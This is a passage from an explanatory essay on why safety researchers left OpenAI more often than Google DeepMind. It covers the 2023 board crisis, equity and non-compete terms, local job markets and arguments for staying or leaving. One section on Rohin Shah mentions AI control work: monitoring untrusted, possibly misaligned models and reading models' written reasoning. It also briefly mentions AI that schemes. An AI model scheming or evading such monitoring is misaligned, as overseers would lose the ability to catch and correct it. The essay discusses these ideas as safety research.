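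The directors who wanted Altman out did not agree on what should follow. On the weekend after the dismissal, they discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Amodei's team in charge of OpenAI. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported that OpenAI's board made the approach, but Sutskever testified that he didn't know who had made the first contact. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was very unhappy about the possible merger. He also disagreed with Helen Toner, another director, who told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

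After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but Sutskever later testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, Brockman was coming back, and Sutskever had lost his board seat.

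OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman apologised for how he had handled his dispute with a former director, saying he should have shown "more grace and care". OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge how the firm weighed the allegations.

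### How Sutskever and Leike broke with the leadership

Altman said after his return that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped they could keep working together, but Sutskever's position had collapsed. Sigal Samuel of Vox reported in May 2024 that Sutskever had not been at the office for about six months and had been helping to lead the Superalignment team remotely. The crisis left the team without a member on the board, and Sutskever, its most senior member, had tried to dismiss Altman, who controlled its budget. Most people who later described the team's computing shortage said it got worse after the crisis.

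When a lawyer asked why he left OpenAI in May 2024, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company, and he did not mention Altman or safety. He had been blunt about Altman elsewhere in the same testimony, so he had little obvious reason to hide a quarrel here. He might have stayed at OpenAI to pursue his idea if the board had succeeded in removing Altman, but nothing he said establishes that. At the 2026 trial, he still defended his role in Altman's dismissal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. By then he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had no financial reason to damage the company.

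Jan Leike, his co-leader, described a conflict over strategy and resources, and did not accuse Altman of lying to him. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month earlier, said more directly that he had lost trust in the leadership.

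Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Brockman then posted a longer answer in both their names, arguing that OpenAI had helped make the world aware of AGI's risks and had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely. They said they were prepared to delay releases if the company needed longer to meet its safety standard. They did not dispute Leike's account of his team's difficulties. The reply might have reassured someone who only disagreed with them about priorities, but someone who had heard similar promises before would want to see the computing power delivered first.

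### DeepMind's leaders

A safety researcher who joined DeepMind in 2017 could have worked under the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis, until he changed roles in August 2026. Shane Legg stayed close to the safety team throughout, and Rohin Shah had been one of its leaders since at least 2022. Researchers who lost an argument with one manager could usually appeal to another they had known for years.

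DeepMind had a serious leadership conflict over Mustafa Suleyman, one of its three founders. He went on leave in August 2019 and moved to a policy job at Google that December. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2021 that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after staff complained that he had bullied them, and that the company had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Suleyman apologised unequivocally to those affected, accepting that he had driven people too hard and that his management style was at times not constructive.

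No known departures from the safety team followed Suleyman's removal. He had mostly run the work on practical applications, including health care, whereas the technical safety group had formed around Legg, so the safety researchers kept their sponsor. Unlike the disputes at OpenAI, this one ended with the company removing a powerful manager about whom staff had complained, which might well have made some of them trust it more. Suleyman also had no new laboratory to offer the safety researchers at the time, since he did not start Inflection AI until 2022.

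The longest-running conflict at the top of DeepMind was with Google, over legal independence. DeepMind's founders and many of its researchers wanted much the same thing from the talks with Google, so when the talks failed, staff had a reason to resent Google but not their own bosses. OpenAI had no parent company, so its safety staff had to direct their objections at the people they worked for.

That protection was weaker by 2026. Alex Turner had disputed Hassabis's claim that Google's AI principles had not changed, so his break with DeepMind, like Amodei's with OpenAI, came partly from losing trust in what a leader said. But Turner did not lead a large group of researchers, and none of the safety team's known leaders resigned with him.

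### Whether conflict explains the timing

If conflict drove people out, they should have left soon after the worst quarrels. The dates support this, up to a point.

| Event at OpenAI | Departure of safety leaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first investment, July 2019 | Amodei, December 2020 | 17 months |
| Hostile peer reviews, March 2020 | Amodei, December 2020 | 9 months |
| Microsoft's larger investment, January 2023 | Sutskever and Leike, May 2024 | 16 months |
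| Promise of computing power, July 2023 | Sutskever and Leike, May 2024 | 10 months |
| Dismissal and return of Altman, November 2023 | Sutskever and Leike, May 2024 | 6 months |

The quarrels were closer in time to the departures than the changes in funding were, but this is weak evidence that they caused the departures, because almost any unhappy resignation follows an argument. A researcher who leaves for lack of computing power will usually have quarrelled with the manager who refused it, and that quarrel will always be more recent than the shortage. Reporters also have more reason to reconstruct arguments that ended in a famous departure than arguments that people got over.

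Many conflicts did not cause immediate departures. Amodei stayed after the plan to raise money from governments, the conflicting promises of 2018 and the shouting in the conference room. DeepMind's safety team stayed through Suleyman's removal and the failed talks with Google. OpenAI's two large losses differed in that the safety researchers' own leaders had lost a fight with the chief executive and no longer expected to win the next one.

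Some of the conflict came from other pressures. OpenAI needed capital, so it negotiated with Microsoft, and Amodei and Altman then fell out over what Altman had said about the negotiations. If OpenAI had been as rich as Google, the two men would have had less to argue about. Leike's dispute is even harder to separate from resources, because his complaints were largely about priorities and computing power.

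Money and chips can't fully explain the turnover at OpenAI. They don't explain why Altman gave Amodei and Brockman promises that seemed to conflict, or why executives wrote hostile reviews of one another. Anthropic also depended on investors, and DeepMind came under strong pressure to ship products after 2022, yet neither lost a large part of its safety staff in the next few years. Most plausibly, commercial pressure and scarce resources gave people at OpenAI reasons to disagree, and distrust of its leaders led people to leave over those disagreements.

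Leadership conflict explains less about the departures in 2026. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai left DeepMind over the pace of the whole industry, and David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture more than any leader's honesty. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had come into conflict with management, but in their case it was the company that said it could no longer trust them with sensitive information.

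### How one departure can lead to others

A respected leader's exit can affect colleagues who had no part in the quarrel. They may reason that someone who sat in the important meetings knows more than they do about whether the company can change. They also lose the person who argued for their projects and budget. The leader may start hiring elsewhere and offer jobs to colleagues who were already vaguely thinking of leaving.

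Employment researchers call the spread of resignations between colleagues turnover contagion. *Turnover Contagion*, by Will Felps, Terence Mitchell and colleagues (2009), covers 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. The researchers measured how strongly employees' ties, their fit with the job and what they would give up by leaving held them in place, and how actively they were looking for other work, then compared these measures with who quit. People were more likely to quit when their co-workers were weakly attached to their jobs and looking elsewhere, even after the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the individual and the group.

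One resignation doesn't always lead to others. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter studied fast-food restaurants in the 1980s and found that people in similar positions in the staff's communication network tended to quit in clusters. In a related study, however, they found that employees who stayed after close friends left became more satisfied and committed. When unhappy friends leave, those who stay no longer hear their complaints. None of these studies covered AI researchers, who are far scarcer than bank or restaurant staff and can find new jobs more easily.

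The authors of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper give a rough idea of how unusual the summer of 2024 was. Eight of the twelve were not known to have left by the time Leike resigned on 14 May. By 26 August, about 3.4 months later, at least three of them had gone: Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. If all eight were still there in mid-May and left at OpenAI's company-wide rate of about 18% a year, the expected number of departures would be

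*8 × (1 − 0.82^(3.4 ÷ 12)) ≈ 0.4*

The chance of three or more departures would be under 1% if each person decided independently, so ordinary attrition is a poor explanation. But the calculation can't separate contagion from a shared cause, because OpenAI also dissolved the team in May. Researchers may have followed Leike, or they may have reacted to the same events that drove him out. Felps and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since co-workers share managers and working conditions that no survey fully captures.

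In 2020, Amodei and six other leaders announced their resignations together at a staff meeting, and OpenAI cut off their accounts before the meeting ended. Roose reported that their exit terms let them recruit the OpenAI staff they wanted for a few weeks, in return for a promise not to poach anyone else for a year. Anyone tempted to follow them had to decide quickly. The terms probably concentrated in one winter some departures that would otherwise have spread over a year or more, and may have prevented others altogether.

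Geoffrey Irving's departure from DeepMind had no such effect, although he led one of its two safety teams. Most of the researchers who wrote the 2024 debate paper appear to have still been at DeepMind 16 months after he left. He had gone to a government institute rather than a rival, and Legg and Shah remained to defend the work, so his colleagues could miss him without concluding that they should leave too.

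## The cost of leaving and the places to go

Researchers who have lost faith in their employer may still stay because they would give up too much by leaving or because no other job looks better. If DeepMind's safety staff had more to lose than OpenAI's, or fewer places to go, they could have stayed longer without being any happier.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI researchers usually receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually over several years. People who quit normally lose their unvested shares and keep the vested ones, but OpenAI put the vested shares at risk too.

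In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox described an OpenAI agreement that barred departing staff from criticising the company for life, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019. A separation letter in Piper's second article, quoted by Hasnain, gave leavers 60 days to sign, but Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* mentions papers that expired after seven days.

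Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he resigned in April 2024. According to a New York Times article republished by NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million and was prepared to lose all of it. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the figure at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion, *simeon_c's Shortform*, he estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One reader assumed he meant unvested shares, because companies more often offer leavers extra money to sign such papers than threaten what they have already earned.

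OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first article. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that contained such provisions. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the clause, though it doesn't prove that he had read it.

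According to CNBC, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also apologised and promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. A later comment in the LessWrong discussion says Kokotajlo got his equity back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that the release covered most former staff but not those with mutual agreements. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI had reportedly promised not to disparage each other, so the release may not have applied to the founders.

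Former staff who kept their shares could still have trouble selling them. OpenAI was a private company, so employees mostly had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers. CNBC (2024) reported that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also typically sold months later, and OpenAI excluded those who had gone to a competitor, so someone who left for Anthropic could have no official way to sell their shares.

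In June 2024 OpenAI gave current and former staff the same limit and let competitors' employees take part. It kept one advantage for current staff, who would go first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. That December about 400 current and former employees were due to sell up to $1.6 billion of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Fortune (2024). That is at most $4 million each on average:

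*$1.6 billion ÷ 400 = $4 million*

Anyone who signed OpenAI's exit agreement kept their equity, so it penalised criticism more than departure. It probably deterred more people from criticising the company than from leaving it. William Saunders resigned without giving a reason, but by June 2024 he was publicly criticising OpenAI's attitude to risk. The rules on selling equity did penalise departure, especially to a rival.

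OpenAI's equity clause was in place when Dario Amodei's group left over the winter of 2020–2021, and still in place when Saunders, Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in 2024. If a high cost of leaving were enough to keep safety researchers, OpenAI should have kept many more of them. The change of terms may have made it easier for others to leave that summer, but OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in the same month, so the two effects are impossible to separate.

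Anthropic, like OpenAI, has paid for a departing employee's silence. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at DeepMind, left Anthropic in 2022 after six months and accepted cash for signing a secret non-disparagement clause. Nanda explains in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that Anthropic did not threaten any pay he had already earned and released him from the clause when he asked. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

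### Non-compete clauses at DeepMind

DeepMind made leaving harder in a different way, through non-compete clauses that stop former employees from working for a rival for a fixed period. British companies often combine these clauses with garden leave, in which the person stays on the payroll without working.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using noncompete clauses for some of its British staff. The restrictions usually lasted six months and less often a year, according to Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*. The length of the paid leave depended on seniority and the strategic importance of the person's work, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025). A former employee said that a year was "forever in AI", because few employers want to hire somebody who can't start for that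 long.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. He was then running AI work at Microsoft, a rival that wanted to hire them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported Google's reply that its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively".

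OpenAI could not have held its San Francisco staff to non-competes. Since 1872 California law has voided contracts that stop people from doing lawful work, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. The state puts competition and workers' freedom to change jobs above an employer's wish to keep them from rivals. In 2023 it extended the ban to agreements signed outside California. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Some of DeepMind's British researchers were considering a move to California to escape theirs.

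To illustrate the cost with invented figures, suppose a researcher in London earns £200,000 a year in salary at DeepMind and another £200,000 in vesting shares. A rival offers her £250,000 a year in salary and £600,000 in shares. During a 12-month restriction, she receives only her £200,000 DeepMind salary. The same pattern would hold for any offer made up mostly of shares.

| Her choice | Salary that year | Shares that year | Total |
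|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at DeepMind | £200,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Resign and wait 12 months | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Join the rival at once, if she could | £250,000 | £600,000 | £850,000 |

The restriction costs her £650,000 compared with joining the rival immediately:

*£850,000 − £200,000 = £650,000*

A six-month restriction would cost half as much. The loss could also be larger if the rival is growing quickly. For example, the rival might offer her £2.4 million of shares over four years and set the number of shares on her first day. If the share price rises by half while she waits, she misses a further £1.2 million of growth. A rival that is keen to hire her could make up some of this with a signing bonus.

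If she wanted to join a nonprofit that pays £130,000, a non-compete aimed at rival companies wouldn't stop her. If Google did enforce it, she would earn £70,000 more by staying at home for the year than by starting work. The clause therefore discourages moves to other AI companies much more than moves to nonprofits or government. Geoffrey Irving's move to a government institute and Josh Engels's move to a nonprofit evaluator fit this pattern, although both had other reasons for their choices.

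It is unclear whether DeepMind's safety researchers had these clauses, because the press reports mention staff working on Gemini but not the safety team. Leike went straight from DeepMind to OpenAI in January 2021, with no known gap, so either he had no long restriction or DeepMind did not enforce it. Alex Turner worked from San Francisco, where a non-compete would have been void. Safety researchers may be more likely to have such clauses now that they work closely with the Gemini teams and know how Google protects its models. But the clauses reported in 2025 are poor evidence about why people stayed in 2018 or 2020.

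### Paying people to stay

Companies can also make leaving more expensive by raising the pay of those who stay. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Sutskever's new company. In 2026 a DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google was giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Google had raised pay once before, when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers.

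No one has reported that safety researchers received any of this money. The companies were mainly competing for people who could build better models, and may have offered alignment researchers much less.

When Turner campaigned against Google's Pentagon contract, he didn't ask a large group of senior staff to threaten to resign together. He explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google could offer the most senior ones $15 million each to stay, and if a few accepted, the rest would stop trusting one another. The figure was hypothetical, but his reasoning shows how selective retention bonuses could prevent a collective exit without satisfying everyone who wanted to leave.

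### Jobs in San Francisco and London

Alternatives to OpenAI appeared earlier around San Francisco than alternatives to DeepMind did around London.

| Period | San Francisco Bay Area | London and Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | OpenAI, academic groups at Berkeley and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute | DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2021–2022 | Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and the nonprofit Redwood Research start work | Conjecture, an alignment start-up, opens |
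| 2023–2024 | METR separates from the Alignment Research Center | The government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research open, Anthropic and OpenAI set up London offices, and the Future of Humanity Institute closes |

In 2021 an OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to keep working on the largest language models could move to Anthropic without leaving the city. A DeepMind researcher who wanted the same would usually have had to emigrate, as Leike did. That meant getting a visa and perhaps moving a family, so even a researcher with a good offer from California might decide to stay.

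This explanation fits OpenAI's second wave of departures better than its first. Amodei's group had to create Anthropic after resigning, so a good local job market can't have drawn them to it, though they did benefit from having investors and experienced engineers nearby in San Francisco. In 2024 Leike and John Schulman could join Anthropic as an existing company.

DeepMind's safety team evidently did not lose most of its staff once London had other employers, which suggests that a lack of alternatives had not been keeping them there. Irving left for the AI Security Institute at the end of 2023, but the team grew quickly that year and the next, and most of the people who wrote its 2024 debate paper were still there in April 2025. The new jobs may have drawn away some people whose departures nobody reported.

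The competition had a larger effect on DeepMind as a whole. Nolan reported that, among the ten companies Zeki tracks, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–2023 to 18.6% in 2025–2026. Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral gained the most. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of hires may have fallen only because other companies started recruiting nearby, but that would still give its staff more choice.

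Anthropic was already attracting people from both companies in 2025. SignalFire found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way round, and eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Yet DeepMind had kept a larger share of its staff than OpenAI. The ratios measure only the balance of moves between two companies, so they can be high even when few people move.

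### Shares in companies about to go public

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could offer something that Google could not, which was shares in a company that had not yet sold stock to the public. Employees can sell Google shares as soon as they vest, but Google is already so large that its value is unlikely to multiply. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in late 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026, when it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*:

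*852 ÷ 157 ≈ 5.4*

An early employee's gain would have been smaller than that, because OpenAI issued new shares in between. Even so, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* counted the planned public offerings as an advantage for both companies. It noted that leading researchers also consider computing power, a company's chances of success and whether its leaders will use power responsibly. A DeepMind employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs".

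Shares of this kind are also risky. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, with about $700,000 of shares that he couldn't sell until OpenAI went public and a lock-up period ended. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He thought their value was unlikely to double after the offering and could plausibly halve, and he advised former colleagues to sell when they could. His shares did not keep him at OpenAI, because he had already earned them and would have had to wait to sell them whether he stayed or left.

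OpenAI had also made it less costly for new staff to leave early. In December 2025 it ended a restriction on when new hires' shares could vest, Fortune (2025) reported. Companies competing for recruits have to offer better terms, and some of those terms make it easier to leave.

None of the three DeepMind safety researchers who resigned publicly in 2026 moved to another leading laboratory for more money. Turner remarked that people who make such moves usually collect a huge bonus, but he left without a new job, and Engels had turned down both Anthropic and OpenAI. These three may not be typical, because safety researchers who left for the money would have had little reason to announce it.

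Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), so new recruits can no longer join before the offering. Existing staff will find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares. If money attracted DeepMind's researchers to Anthropic, fewer of them should now move there.

### Whom each company hired

DeepMind's safety staff may also have stayed longer because the lab attracted different people to begin with. People who enjoy slow, careful research and want to publish may have preferred DeepMind, which in 2022 offered its alignment researchers wide freedom to choose their projects. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year deadline for its goal, which would appeal to people who thought there was little time left. If such people come to believe their work is failing, they have a strong reason to leave quickly.

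Kokotajlo is an example of that urgency. By June 2024 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027 and thought it 70% likely that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. A year in the wrong job uses up a third of the remaining time for someone who expects AGI in three years, but only a twentieth for someone who expects it in 20. The second person has more time to wait to see whether a new manager or a reorganisation improves things.

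Some who stayed at DeepMind, such as Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, were also worried about the pace of AI development. Leike spent at least three and a half years at DeepMind and about three years and four months at OpenAI. If OpenAI's conditions alone made people leave sooner, one might expect his stay there to have been much shorter. One career isn't enough to settle the matter, particularly as he left the two companies for different reasons.

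Differences in hiring also don't explain well why people left when they did. Most of the Superalignment team was still at OpenAI at the end of 2023, and many had left by the following August. Their personalities can't have changed much in those eight months, but their leaders, budget and finally their team did. Hiring could still have made the losses worse if OpenAI had recruited people who were quicker to act on disappointment.

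The best test of whether hiring explains the gap would follow researchers who received offers from both companies at about the same time. Both employers wanted them, so they should resemble one another more than the two workforces do. They may still have chosen according to taste, so the study would also have to account for when they expected AGI before joining, how much they cared about publishing and how long they had stayed in earlier jobs. If researchers who were similar in these ways stayed equally long at both companies, hiring would explain most of the gap. If those at OpenAI still left sooner, their experience there would be the more likely cause. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the field is so small that even a complete one might not give a clear answer.

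## What staying and leaving say about a safety team

DeepMind kept a larger share of its safety researchers than OpenAI did, but that alone doesn't mean its team is healthier, because some people stay in jobs they no longer believe in and others leave jobs they were doing well.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, and people who expect to stay for a while have more reason to complain.

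When dissatisfied people can easily leave, fewer may complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even as they lost freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they had already switched to lorries, and the railways could rely on public money to cover the lost revenue. Similarly, if the most worried researchers on a safety team in San Francisco can easily move to a rival laboratory, they will probably leave first, and managers may then hear fewer objections.

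Voice is also less effective when nobody can leave, because managers can safely ignore people who have no alternative. Hirschman thought it worked best when members could leave but were reluctant to. OpenAI took Sam Altman back in November 2023 after more than 700 employees threatened to leave, which fits this idea. In 2026 about 600 Google employees opposed classified military work, with no known threat to resign, and Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI could hardly have survived without those 700 people, while Google could easily replace 600.

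### Four reasons for staying

A retention count includes everyone who stays, whatever their reason. Hirschman's distinction helps separate four reasons for staying, which lead people to behave differently when a company starts to neglect safety.

| Reason | The researcher's position | Likely response if the company gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Thinks the company's approach is about right | Objects or leaves after changing their mind |
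| Influence | Has serious doubts but can still change things | Objects, and leaves if objecting stops working |
| Habit | No longer asks whether to stay | Carries on |
| Constraint | Would leave if it cost less | Keeps quiet until the cost falls |

Rohin Shah seems to stay at DeepMind partly because he agrees with it. He told Wiblin that he finds it plausible that AI systems will end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but has seen no compelling argument that this will happen by default. However, he signed the July 2026 statement about slowing AI development, so he doesn't agree with everything the industry is doing.

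Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is a clearer case of somebody who stays despite serious doubts. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the blogger Antonin (2026) quotes Hubinger's public reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

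Habit is harder to detect, because people rarely give it as their reason. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race between AI companies as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Hirschman described a related trap, based on former White House official James Thomson's account of colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War. Others in government treated the doubters as official dissenters, let them speak, and discounted their objections as predictable. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty, while the policy continued. A safety researcher who objects at every launch meeting and is always overruled could easily mistake being heard for having influence.

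Unvested shares and non-compete clauses are the obvious constraints on leaving. Antonin, citing Axios, writes that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which few people can afford to do. Other constraints aren't financial. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, the independent evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel that their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

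### Shah's case for working inside

Shah thinks company safety teams are probably "the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe. His reason is that a safety method protects nobody until someone builds it into a model that people use, and the company's own staff have to do that.

Outsiders can still supply ideas. Shah credits the nonprofit Redwood Research with the outside work most useful to DeepMind. That work is on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. Redwood distinguished between trusted and untrusted models and showed how to compare protections by both safety and usefulness. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's work gave it a better way to evaluate the monitoring. Shah expects DeepMind to rely mainly on arguments of this kind in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment.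 Using outside research this way requires staff who understand it and have the authority to apply it.

Shah's claim covers only technical work. He expects governance to lag if AI speeds up research, and speeding up governance is one of the two things he would do if he had to change careers.

The argument also depends on Shah's view that AI companies are better thought of as apathetic than hostile. A researcher whose proposal fails at an apathetic company should return with a more precise version, but doing that at a hostile one would waste years. Shah's evidence includes the tests DeepMind runs before each launch, which he said can stop a release if the results are bad enough. Those tests mostly cover present-day harms, such as helping somebody write a suicide note or inciting violence. Such harms would embarrass Google immediately, so its willingness to stop a launch over them is weak evidence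 of how it would treat a more speculative danger.

Finally, patience makes sense only if there is enough time. Shah expects AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into them, so developers should see many problems coming. In December 2025 he said companies were training models by trial and error on tasks lasting a week at most. He expects such training to teach a model to pursue short-term rewards, which is less dangerous than pursuing ambitious goals over years. His median estimate was that people would be able to monitor models' written reasoning for another four or five years.

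If AI begins to speed up its own development, Shah thinks it can speed up alignment research nearly as much, because the two kinds of research are so similar. But this requires the company to be willing to devote computing power to alignment, which can't be taken for granted after the Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI. People also disagree about how much time is left. Benton thinks agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years. Someone who shares his forecast could accept everything Shah says about how companies work and still conclude that patient persuasion is too slow.

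### Turner's case against

Alex Turner had followed much of Shah's advice about making proposals easy to accept. His 25-page alternative to the Pentagon contract included exact wording. The review body he proposed would have given Google's cloud business two of its seven seats and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. The senior policy staff never gave him an assessment of the proposal. They may have neglected it because they were busy and apathetic, or because they had already decided to sign, and we can't tell which from their silence.

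When people tell Turner that they stay to steer the company, he asks, "What steering?" His main argument doesn't depend on their motives. He thinks the contract may have been the clearest red line Gemini will ever face, and that safety-minded insiders should have had their greatest influence there; but they won no binding concession.

The result is strong evidence that insiders had little control over military sales. It is weaker evidence about the rest of their work, because a safety team has far more influence over how Google trains and monitors Gemini than over which customers buy it. Nobody knows what terms the contract would have had without the insiders. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, although Turner thought the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. He also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently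 after an ethics review.

Turner's argument about pledges is harder to answer. In 2018 Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and other senior staff promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Turner thinks that signatories who stayed after the Pentagon deal should explain how staying fits the pledge, say why they no longer hold it, or quit. He argues that if they stay and say nothing, anyone negotiating with them will learn that "these safety people will not act, even at their own brightest line".

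A pledge works like a threat of exit made in advance, and its force depends on whether the employer believes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing a contract would cost Google $300 million and losing a star scientist would cost it $1 billion. On money alone, Google should refuse the contract only if it thinks the chance of the scientist leaving is above 30%:

*$300 million ÷ $1 billion = 30%*

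If the scientist stays after Google breaks the pledge once, managers may put the chance of a resignation at 10% next time. The expected loss is then only $100 million, so they sign. Dean left Google that August, but no public information connects his departure with the contract, and by then he could no longer change its terms by threatening to leave.

One reader replied to Turner that if Google openly defied the government, it would mostly lose money and staff with integrity, and that a company may do more good by agreeing to the government's terms and then quietly not cooperating. Turner answered that the contract gave Google little opportunity to do this, because Google had given up any power to veto particular uses.

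### Bengio's call and the replies

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, went further than Turner. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He acknowledged that researchers inside these companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work did too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

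Bengio also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying, because for years he made the same mistake of believing what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. He now offers an alternative through LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and it needed people. So he has an interest in the departures he recommends, much as Shah has an interest in people joining DeepMind.

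A common reply is that leaving changes little because somebody else will take the job. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues that companies have plenty of equally talented applicants who don't care about existential risk. He advises people to take alignment jobs, state their red lines publicly before they start, and coordinate with colleagues if they resign. He and Turner disagree about how much insiders can do, but both want commitments that an employer can believe.

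The replacement argument is hard to combine with Shah's. If a company can quickly find someone just as good, a departure does little harm to its safety work, apart from the loss of the leaver's own concern about catastrophe. If good people are scarce, as Shah said they were in early 2025, the departure does real damage, but the company can't simply fill the vacancy. Which is true probably depends on the person's seniority and knowledge of the company's own systems.

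The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case for keeping safety staff in place. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his term for the view that companies, their employees and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever their competitors do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead, so that they can use their lead for alignment research just before superintelligence arrives. That fallback needs strong safety teams inside the leading companies, and mass resignations would weaken them.

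Invented figures help to show what the argument turns on. Suppose that the chance of a global pause is 10%, and that the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a pause. Without one, it is 60% if the leading companies have strong safety teams and 50% if those teams have gone. If the staff stay, the overall chance of a good outcome is

*10% × 90% + 90% × 60% = 63%*

To match that, a mass departure would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 32.5%:

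*32.5% × 90% + 67.5% × 50% = 63%*

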